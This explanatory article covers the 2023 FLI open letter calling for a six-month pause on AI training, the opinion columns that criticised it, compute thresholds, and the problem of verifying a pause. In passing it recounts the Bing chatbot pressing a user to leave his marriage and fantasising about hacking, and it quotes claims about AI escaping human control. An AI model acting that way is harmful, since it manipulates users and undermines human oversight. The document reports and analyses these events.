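# Opinion columnists' case against the 2023 six-month AI pause letter

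## What did the letter ask for?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter of some six hundred words to the laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI). Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, dated the letter 22 March. The text became public on 28 and 29 March, two weeks after GPT-4 came out.

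Opinion writers, including several in Bloomberg's opinion section, wrote about the letter within days, and many argued against it. Much of their case depends on details of the text, such as exactly what the laboratories would have had to stop and for how long.

### GPT-4 and training runs

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its predictions on a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, people judge the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. The computation that produces the model is called the training run. A customer who types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is using the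 existing model, which doesn't require a new run.

Runs of this size are expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments published three weeks after the letter, says that a model like GPT-4 needs thousands of specialised chips running for months. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, citing competition and safety. The paper relies on an outside estimate that the run took about eight times the compute of the next largest model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database, lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. People in the field call such a model a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Epoch AI defines the term more narrowly, counting only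 models in the top five by training compute at their release.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. On a simulated American bar exam it scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at around the top 10% of test takers; its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. FLI cited OpenAI's report as evidence that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", so the letter's argument rests partly on these results, which are less solid than they looked in March 2023. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts a reanalysis by Martinez (2023) that put the bar exam score at only the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July, a more representative group. Even by that estimate, GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own table had GPT-4 below the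 5th percentile in competitive programming, and the company warned that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

FLI asked for a pause on training but not on use. The letter doesn't argue for that choice, but OpenAI's report and FLI's later paper provide most of an argument. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after fine-tuning. The ability came from pre-training, so a model already has it by the end of a run. A finished model is also a file that people can copy. In early March 2023, someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected users, and anyone could then download it. Only a handful of companies could afford a frontier training run, whereas anyone with an account could use the resulting model.

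FLI worried about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear in a larger model though nobody set out to train them. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from far smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and GPT-4's loss fell very close to it. But nobody can tell from a low loss which tasks a model can do. OpenAI also forecast how many coding problems GPT-4 would solve on part of one test, but acknowledged in the same report that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. If developers can learn what a model can do only by training it, a rule that applies only once the model is in use takes effect after those capabilities already exist.

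Some critics objected to what the letter proposed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also said OpenAI's work on top of GPT-4 raised safety issues that the letter left out. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) quoted a similar complaint in Fortune from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan saw the real danger in existing models that companies were connecting to the internet, where a mistake could cost someone money or injure them. A halt to training would not by itself have addressed that problem, although FLI also wanted laboratories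 to use the time to make existing systems safer.

### The text, in order

The letter opens with the premise that AI able to compete with people poses profound risks and that nobody is planning for it carefully enough. FLI wrote that laboratories had instead spent recent months in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control.

FLI then asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate every job including the satisfying ones, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. These four rhetorical questions covered both harms that were already visible in 2023 and ones that nobody had seen, and some people signed without believing in all of them. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens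 Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, Wired's report of 29 March, includes remarks from Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who signed. He said he was not personally concerned about existential dangers but wanted people to have some experience with one model before companies raced to build the next. FLI concluded that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

The letter also said that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the risks. The larger the possible effects, the better founded that confidence must be. This condition goes well beyond a six-month pause, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and has no expiry date. To support it, FLI cited OpenAI, which had written that a time might come when outsiders should review a new system before its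 training began, and when the leading developers should agree to limit how fast their compute grew. FLI agreed and added, "That point is now."

The letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", but the letter named no government, law or agency for the purpose. Kahn noticed on the first day that it also did not define "powerful" or explain how the pause would be verified. Within days, FLI suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold of compute.

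The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and stated no test for ending it. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* described the same request as a pause until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe. That could take much longer than six months, depending on how hard such protocols are to write.

The main work of the pause was to be writing shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Laboratories and independent experts would draw them up, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote offers a legal precedent for this standard from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose principles require that AI systems not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That requirement is weaker because it allows a reasonable amount of risk, while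 "beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. Meanwhile, researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret.

Developers should also work with policymakers to speed up the governance of AI. FLI listed seven things as a minimum:

- regulators that deal only with AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and tracking of large stocks of computing power
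- watermarks and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The letter ends hopefully, saying that people could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems they already had and that society had paused dangerous technologies before, including human cloning.

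### What the letter left alone

FLI's letter described the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race to ever larger models, not a halt to AI research. Work on models up to GPT-4's level could continue, as could safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the call did not cover systems already on the market and concerned a very small number of developers. ChatGPT, including its GPT-4 version, would have stayed available throughout.

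An early draft of the letter, quoted by Wired, mistakenly included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to be paused. OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5, and FLI's final text omits the phrase. Two weeks later Altman was still correcting the claim, and said that OpenAI would not start "for some time". If that was true, the pause would have kept OpenAI from starting a training run, not interrupted one. OpenAI also said it had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between training the model and releasing it, so a pause on training would not have delayed new products until months later.

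### Authors and signatories

FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several organisations that work on AI, as well as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other signatories did not contribute to the letter and learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. Elon Musk was one of them, though he also funded and advised FLI (Hendrix, 2023, *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*).

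The prominent signatories came from several backgrounds. They included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three research scientists at Google's DeepMind laboratory. Emad Mostaque also signed, although his company, Stability AI, was building AI models itself. According to Perrigo's Time article *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), no OpenAI employee had signed by Tuesday 28 March; Altman's name had appeared and then disappeared, one of several doubtful signatures in the first days. Someone had shared the letter on social media before FLI meant to publish it, which helps explain why accounts of the date differ. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) gives Wednesday 29 March.

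Reported signature counts conflict. On 29 March, Perrigo reported more than 1,000 signatures and Kahn more than 1,100. Two days later, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the number as "over 20,000" in its April paper, and its 5 May copy of the letter shows 27,565. The newsletter may have counted unchecked entries, but FLI gave no explanation, and the May figure is the better one for spring 2023. The total had passed 30,000 by September, when FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and it stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

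### The defenders' documents and the opinion pages

FLI's defence of the letter rests mainly on two documents. In the FAQ, first published on 31 March 2023, FLI answers questions that critics and journalists had raised. FLI calls it a "live document" that it will keep updating, and notes that the replies do not necessarily represent the signatories. *Policymaking in the Pause*, a 14-page paper published on 12 April and revised a week later, sets out seven recommendations for governments. They closely follow the letter's own list but omit institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

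The critics wrote in three forms that are easy to confuse. A column is the work of a paper's regular opinion writer and commits nobody else. An editorial is unsigned and gives the view of the paper itself. An op-ed comes from an outside contributor, often someone with a stake or an expertise in the subject. Across all three, the case against the letter comes down to five objections:

- Nobody could have enforced a pause or checked that laboratories were keeping to it.
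- Chinese developers would have carried on and caught up.
- The technology had already spread too far for a pause to matter.
- Six months would have become a lasting brake on progress.
- The signatories were serving their own interests.

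## Which columnists opposed the letter, and did their papers agree?

Bloomberg Opinion, Bloomberg's commentary section, published three critical pieces in little more than a week. Its technology columnist, Parmy Olson, wrote *Elon Musk wants chatbots to pause; it’s too late*, and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023). The third piece, *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023), is an editorial, so it is the only one that represents Bloomberg's own position.

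Other outlets reprint Bloomberg's columns, sometimes days later, so a reprint's date may not be the original publication date. Cowen's column is dated 3 April. Olson wrote that the letter "went viral this week", so her column dates from between 29 March and 2 April. The trade site ITPro Today ran the editorial on 6 April under the byline "Bloomberg News". The editors dated the letter to the previous week, so they probably wrote the piece between 3 and 6 April.

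Political magazines and websites responded just as quickly. Peter Franklin, a former policy adviser, replied to the letter on 29 March in UnHerd (2023), a British comment site. Reason's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey (2023), gave a libertarian response the next day in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* Jawad Iqbal wrote *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause on the AI race* for The Spectator, a conservative British weekly; the copy in The Spectator Australia is dated 31 March. The American conservative magazine National Review published *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch* on its blog soon after the letter came out.

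Outside contributors followed in April and May. Three policy researchers wrote *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) for the website of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Peter Vessenes, a technologist and cryptocurrency investor, wrote *The AI 'Pause' Proposal Is Deceptive and Alarmingly Hazardous* (2023) for CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. Michael Strain's *Kill the Chatbots?* (2023) discussed the economic disruption. On 22 June, Reason (2023) ran a second article against the pause.

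| Writer | Outlet | Date in 2023 | Kind of piece | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Franklin | UnHerd | 29 March | Column | China would not stop, so the West must carry on |
| Bailey | Reason | 30 March | Column | The letter demands foresight that people do not have |
| Iqbal | The Spectator | 31 March | Column | The fear is hysteria, and less scrupulous rivals would fill the gap |
| Olson | Bloomberg Opinion | 29 March–2 April | Column | Companies are already connecting ChatGPT to their systems |
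| Not shown | National Review | Soon after the letter | Blog post | The alarm is a pitch for public money and new agencies |
| Cowen | Bloomberg Opinion | 3 April | Column | Politicians could extend the delay indefinitely |
| The editors | Bloomberg Opinion | 3–6 April | Editorial | A pause would grow into a general opposition to progress |
| Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Messerole | AEI | 6 April | Think-tank blog post | Existing law can manage most of the risks |
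| Vessenes | CoinDesk | 12 April | Op-ed | A few billionaires should not decide what is safe for the world |
| Strain | Business & Finance | 12 May | Op-ed | Governments should ease the disruption and let the technology proceed |
| Not shown | Reason | 22 June | Article | Earlier prophecies of catastrophe failed |

Two of these writers were less hostile than their place in the table suggests. Olson called the letter odd and overblown and thought it might be too late for a pause to help, but she did not argue that a pause would do harm. Franklin wrote in UnHerd that the letter mattered. He shared the signatories' fear of AI and rejected the pause only because he saw no way to make China join.

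Bloomberg's editors credited America's lead in digital technology to its restraint in regulating, and linked to a recent study by Thierer, who worked at the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation. Thierer praised the editorial on the blog Technology Liberation Front and thanked the editors for the link. He was campaigning against the pause at the time, so his study gives their historical claim less independent support than a reader might assume.

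### The Wall Street Journal's columnists

Peggy Noonan wrote in the Wall Street Journal the week the letter came out that AI development should stop for a few years, much longer than the letter's six months. Noonan is a political columnist and former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan, and most of her argument in *A Six-Month AI Pause?* concerns the people who run the industry.

She began with the speed of the work. Companies were in a furious race, and almost nobody regulated them, because nobody knew how to do it or even exactly what to regulate. Even the developers could not fully explain how their systems reached an answer. Noonan added three warnings from other people:

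- Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had published a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot six weeks earlier. The chatbot produced fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him and pressed him to leave his marriage.
- Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, had written in the Journal that AI was the biggest change in human thinking since the invention of printing. He asked what would happen if people could not completely control it.
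- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He had expected the technology to take another 20 to 50 years.

The Bing conversation is the weakest of the three. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction about rebellious machines, so a chatbot's statement that it wants to be free is poor evidence that it wants anything. The episode is better evidence that Microsoft had released a product without knowing how it would behave in a long conversation. According to Noonan, Microsoft in effect thanked users for finding flaws in an early model.

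Noonan then quoted and agreed with the letter's line that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions. She argued that the companies building AI will also set its moral limits, simply because they are building it, and their record gave her "a shiver of real fear". The Journal had reported that Facebook knew its Instagram service was toxic for some teenage girls, kept the research secret and changed almost nothing. She wrote that Facebook also knew its algorithms encouraged anger and political polarisation, but did not stop this because people might then have used the site less. She also listed accusations that Google had engaged in monopolistic practices, hidden an accidental exposure of users' data, misled advertisers and spied on employees who were organising protests.

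Noonan compared AI with the early internet. She wrote that the internet's inventors promised that connecting the world would make people wiser, and that nobody foresaw the harm. She traced much of that harm to the founders' need to be rich, celebrated and powerful, and called them, as a group, "morally and ethically shallow". She thought AI would be only as good as the people who made it, so a six-month pause was not enough. She wanted a pause of a few years, during which the world's governments and thinkers could meet in what she called a "World Congress".

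Her argument from the companies' record does not depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A reader who thinks GPT-4 is merely a clever text generator can still doubt that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would act on evidence that its own AI was doing harm. Her argument also weakens the Bloomberg editorial's claim that companies have every incentive to make their products safe. If the Journal's reporting on Instagram was right, a large company had found harm in its own product and had a commercial reason not to fix it.

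Noonan said much less about how a pause would work. She did not say who would impose one for several years, how anyone would check compliance, or what Chinese laboratories would do in the meantime. She also wrote that nobody knew what to regulate, which makes it hard to see what the World Congress would have to settle before work could resume. Most of the practical objections to a six-month pause apply more strongly to one lasting several years.

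Noonan's column represents only her own view. Andy Kessler, another Journal columnist, was far less worried than she was about the danger. In a piece excerpted in National Review's *AI: A Thinking Machine, Not So Much*, he mocked the idea that machines would soon be sentient and told readers not to fall for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task. He was criticizing the idea of AGI there, not the letter. Like Noonan, he wasn't writing for the paper's editorial board.

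### Niall Ferguson and his Bloomberg colleagues

Niall Ferguson, a historian and Bloomberg columnist, was far more alarmed than Bloomberg's editors. He wrote his column at about the same time as their editorial, and the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reprinted it on 9 April as *The aliens have landed, and we created them*. He started from an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had written that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and he wanted a complete worldwide moratorium rather than a six-month pause.

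Ferguson treated this as a serious possibility. He thought that Yudkowsky and the letter's signatories shared a motive, the belief that superhuman AI without international rules risked catastrophe. In his view, the only real difference was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could write such rules within six months, and Ferguson thought Yudkowsky was almost certainly right. His account makes the signatories sound more united than they were. Peter Stone, for example, had signed while saying that existential dangers did not worry him personally. The two proposals also differed in scope, since FLI wanted to stop only training runs beyond GPT-4.

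Ferguson used nuclear and biological weapons to show how long such rules take. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, and it limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons but did not abolish the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviet Union never stopped its research. Ferguson concluded that if AI was potentially as dangerous as these weapons, a six-month pause would achieve little, and Yudkowsky's complete freeze had about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan.

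AI also differed from the older weapons in that private companies did most of the research, which made a halt harder. According to figures Ferguson cited from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, private investors put $92 billion into AI worldwide in 2022, more than half of it in the United States, and companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models while universities produced three. But the letter covered only the handful of companies able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so these industry-wide figures are a poor measure of how hard it would be to stop them.

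He was not certain the comparison with the bomb was right. Critics of Yudkowsky, he wrote, wanted people to imagine something closer to the harmless digital pets in a story by science-fiction writer Ted Chiang than to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. But he complained that AI's defenders all seemed to have heavy investments in it, and that most of them admitted that machines more intelligent than people carried at least some risk. He gave the example of his friend Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, whose position he summed up as a request to trust the responsible developers because the irresponsible ones would otherwise get there first.

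Ferguson, Noonan and the Bloomberg editors all thought six months was too short to change much, but they drew different conclusions. Noonan asked for a pause of years instead. The editors thought a brief pause would do little harm in itself and objected to what might follow. Ferguson saw the proposal's short length as a sign of how badly the available remedies matched the danger.

Opinion elsewhere was just as mixed. In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, technology newsletter writer Casey Newton reached the opposite conclusion from Cowen. He gave Musk's views little weight, but the signatories' collective argument persuaded him, and he thought a brief pause was a minor request. The Week's *Do we need to pause the 'out-of-control' AI arms race* collected further reactions. On a Slate podcast, Emily Bazelon worried that AI might resemble the atomic bomb, with no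 rules to contain it. Shira Ovide of The Washington Post wrote that these systems were "tools and not magic", which people could decline to use where they did not fit, a view compatible with either supporting or opposing a pause.

### Where the critics contradicted each other

By 30 March, Fortune was already covering the disagreement among the letter's opponents. David Meyer (2023) sorted their complaints in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. The linguist Emily Bender accused FLI of hype. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor objected that a pause would not reduce the harm from existing systems. One technology executive thought too much money was at stake for anyone to stop, and an investor asked why the West should hand China an advantage. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, feared the precedent of governments halting a technology they did not understand.

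The complaint about hype is hard to reconcile with the fear of foreign rivals, because if the next models will be unimpressive, it matters less who builds them first. National Review's writer made both arguments in one piece. The writer endorsed Bender's complaint and relayed the view that AGI is decades away, if it is possible at all, then warned that a moratorium would cede the field to foreign companies and armed forces. The writer could hold both positions, since semi-autonomous weapons and cyber attacks do not require a machine that thinks like a person, but would then have to concede that AI well short of AGI can be dangerous, which is part of what FLI was claiming.

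The clearest disagreement was at Bloomberg, over whether anything was keeping AI companies in check. The editors denied that there was an out-of-control race. They wrote that liability law, consumer protection, politics and customers' opinions already constrained the AI business like any other, and that governments could add research funding, published guidance and transparency rules. Their columnist Olson, writing within days of them, described companies rushing to connect ChatGPT to their own systems while its makers could test only a fraction of the ways the public might misuse it. She also complained that a few increasingly secretive firms held most of the capability.

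Olson and the editors differed partly over timing. Liability law works mainly after an injury, when a customer sues and the prospect of paying damages makes other companies more careful. That may be enough where the harm is limited and a court can trace it to somebody. Olson worried about the period before anyone knows what the harms are. A business that lets a chatbot write and run code may discover the danger only when something goes wrong, and the injured person may not know which company is responsible. The editors named the laws they relied on but did not explain how those laws would deal with such a case. Olson did not say which new rule she wanted.

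Several critics also shared the premise that people learn about a technology by using it, without noticing that it could support other conclusions. Bailey argued that this learning happens by trial and error, and approved of OpenAI's policy of releasing weaker models first to learn from them. Olson agreed that nobody knows all of a system's risks until the public uses it, and so called the public "guinea pigs". Both described release as an experiment, but Bailey judged it by what developers and society would learn, while Olson considered who would be harmed by the errors.

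Franklin based his whole case on competition with China, and Bailey, Cowen and Iqbal also raised it. Neither the Bloomberg editorial nor Olson's column mentions it, so their objections would still apply if China had agreed to pause.

The atomic bomb was a favourite comparison, but Franklin and Iqbal drew different lessons from it. Franklin, in UnHerd, compared a pause to President Roosevelt halting work on the bomb in 1944 and expecting Hitler and Stalin to do the same. Iqbal opened with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter, which urged Roosevelt to begin that work for fear of a German bomb. He then quoted Einstein's later statement that he would not have "lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail. Iqbal concluded that the future is hard to predict. Einstein's regret is also a warning against racing a rival who may be further behind than he seems, yet Iqbal went straight on to argue that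 rivals would quickly fill any gap a moratorium left.

### Later columns

Cowen returned to the subject after Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and began speaking publicly about AI's dangers. In a column that the Minneapolis Star Tribune reprinted, Cowen asked whether AI researchers were the right people to judge what AI would do to society. He compared them with public health officials during the COVID-19 pandemic, who had training in safety but not, he thought, in weighing trade-offs.

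Cowen argued that a proper assessment would weigh the dangers of AI against the dangers it might reduce, such as cancer, climate change or an approaching asteroid. It would also count the benefit of freeing people from old kinds of work, which has been a main source of material progress. Cowen trusted Hinton's judgement less because of Hinton's remarks on unemployment. He also thought that how a large number of different AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do, was as much a question for social science as for computer science.

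Cowen then said he assumed that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that nations will always compete, that intellectuals talk themselves into doom too easily, and that intelligence matters less in human affairs than clever people suppose. From this he concluded that the way to make AI safe was to build it and fix problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion". He acknowledged that people who feared AI started from different assumptions, and that no group of experts could say whose were more realistic.

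That admission also weakens Cowen's earlier column. In April he had written flatly that a slowdown would damage American national security and accomplish very little. If the debate comes down to prior beliefs, as he now said, those forecasts rest on his own prior beliefs. He complained that the other side had no systematic analysis of costs and benefits, but he did not provide one either. His point about expertise is stronger. Knowing how to train a neural network, the kind of program behind GPT-4, does not qualify anyone to predict the labour market, so Hinton's eminence alone could not settle that part of the argument.

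Reason's second article in June extended the historical argument. It cited forecasts that three quarters of all animal species would be extinct before 2000 and that a peak in oil production would bring war and starvation, and recommended taking fears about AI "with a grain of salt". These examples show that confident predictions of doom are often wrong, but they can't establish how likely this particular danger is, because a list of failed predictions leaves out any warnings that proved correct or that people heeded in time.

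A columnist for the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, supported "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 appeal signed by 1,376 employees of AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At least a quarter of them withheld their names. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and said that governments and industry might need a way to gain more time. The columnist went much further, writing that AI could already improve itself without humans controlling it or even being aware of it.

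Much of the column attacks the idea of an AI arms race, in which any country that slows down loses. Franklin and Cowen had relied on that idea in 2023, and the columnist called it a "straitjacket" that the Trump administration had accepted without question. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, replied that probably no nation wins a race to the bottom. If he is right, getting ahead of China is worth much less than the critics assumed. But his reply gives each country only a reason to want the race to end, not an assurance that the others will stop, and the columnist did not say where that assurance would come from.

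## Could anyone have enforced a six-month pause?

The headline of Ronald Bailey's column in Reason, published on 30 March 2023, called the pause a bad idea that "won't work anyway". Most of the column defends trial and error against the letter's demand for foresight. Bailey's only argument that a pause wouldn't work was that the Chinese government and Chinese developers probably wouldn't agree to one. He did not doubt that American and European governments could stop their own laboratories. He wrote that a moratorium there would "certainly delay" the benefits of new systems, which could happen only if the laboratories obeyed. He also praised an OpenAI statement without mentioning an awkward line in it, quoted in FLI's letter, about leading developers agreeing to limit how fast their compute grows.

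Andrew Ng made the practical objection that Bailey had promised in his headline. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a newsletter he wrote after discussing the letter online with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Ng called a pause "unworkable" unless governments intervened, which he thought would be even worse for competition and innovation.

The complaint that a pause was unworkable combines three claims: the request was too vague to obey, nobody could have checked whether a laboratory was obeying it, and no company would have stopped while its competitors continued. FLI could have fixed vague wording quickly, but checking compliance would have required inspectors with access to the laboratories, and better wording could not have made companies willing to stop.

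### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could have meant

The Future of Life Institute suggested a compute threshold in its FAQ, on the grounds that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power. The institute could have specified a number but did not.

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the calculations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed the chips actually reach, and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a laboratory has 25,000 chips, each rated at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, which is the speed of the A100, a Nvidia chip that many laboratories used at the time. The chips reach 35% of that speed and run for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

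25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about the same. FLI could therefore have asked laboratories not to start any run above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory would have known whether a planned run exceeded that limit, because it needs the same four numbers to budget for the run. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's compute would not have mattered much, since any round number close to the estimate would have worked as the limit.

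A compute threshold weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a laboratory that stayed just under the threshold could, after six months, train a model that would have needed 1.7 times as much compute when the pause began. That factor would have reached 8 after two years and about 38 by September 2026.

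This is a serious problem for a ban that lasts years. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, says that with better methods and faster chips, somebody will eventually be able to train an advanced model on a laptop. A factor of 1.7 over six months is much less alarming. Nora Belrose, a participant in that debate, predicted that laboratories would also exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters than GPT-4 but using them more efficiently. Defining frontier models by compute instead closes that loophole, but laboratories could still use the permitted compute more efficiently.

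Even a well-drafted threshold would not have stopped most of the laboratories' work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the letter, pointed out in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that companies could go on collecting data, fine-tuning GPT-4 and improving their methods. They could then train GPT-5 six months late and get a model almost six months better. He expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, and valued it mainly as practice in cooperation. His argument counters the fear that a pause would wreck American AI, but it also supports Ng's point that six months would have achieved little directly.

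Governments have since written compute thresholds into law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and since August 2025 it has required developers of such models to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. These laws show that legislators can define a frontier training run clearly enough for a company to know when it is covered. But they allow large runs if developers meet duties such as reporting and publishing safety plans, whereas a pause would have forbidden the runs.

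No one has settled on a better measure than compute. In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law to slow the most capable models. According to the Chinese-language version of UA.News' report, he considered capping the compute that companies use to improve AI, or forbidding them to train and release models above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. He preferred to limit ability but left the level for regulators to set.

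OpenAI suggested tracking a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Neither perplexity nor the loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4 shows which dangerous tasks a model can do. FLI's phrase was vague partly because of bad drafting and partly because of a scientific problem that the companies have not solved.

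### How anyone would have checked

FLI did not explain in its letter how to verify a pause, but its April paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, recommended mandatory outside audits and regulation of access to computing power. Those measures needed new laws and agencies, which no government could have had ready in time to check a pause that was supposed to begin at once. Wired's reporter thought governments were unlikely to impose any moratorium within six months (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*).

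The 25,000 A100s in the example above would draw up to 10 megawatts before cooling, at 400 watts each, and a company couldn't easily hide a building that uses so much electricity. But an inspector couldn't tell from the electricity use whether the company was training a new model. FLI's pause allowed companies to keep serving their customers, and the same chips can answer ChatGPT's users or train its successor. Counting the chips wouldn't have been enough either, because the amount of computation also depends on how efficiently the laboratory uses them. If it raised their speed from 35% to 50% of the rated maximum, they would produce 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days. An inspector would have needed the company's own records or people inside the company.

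Employees who might report a violation were probably the best check available in 2023. Only a handful of companies could afford a training run covered by the pause, and each would have needed many engineers to keep quiet about it. Releasing a much larger model days after the pause ended would also have raised suspicion. Such evidence might have been strong enough to catch a large, deliberate violation, but too weak to reassure a nervous competitor from week to week.

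Later research has mostly been about agreements between countries, which are harder to check because the parties trust each other less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. This supports the critics' doubts about enforcing a pause in 2023, but not the idea that a pause could never be enforced.

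*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a fuller plan. It would limit training by FLOP thresholds, which governments would check by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. The paper describes the plan as technically sound for the AI of the time, but warns that changes in how companies develop AI could weaken it. It also acknowledges that the political will for the plan did not exist.

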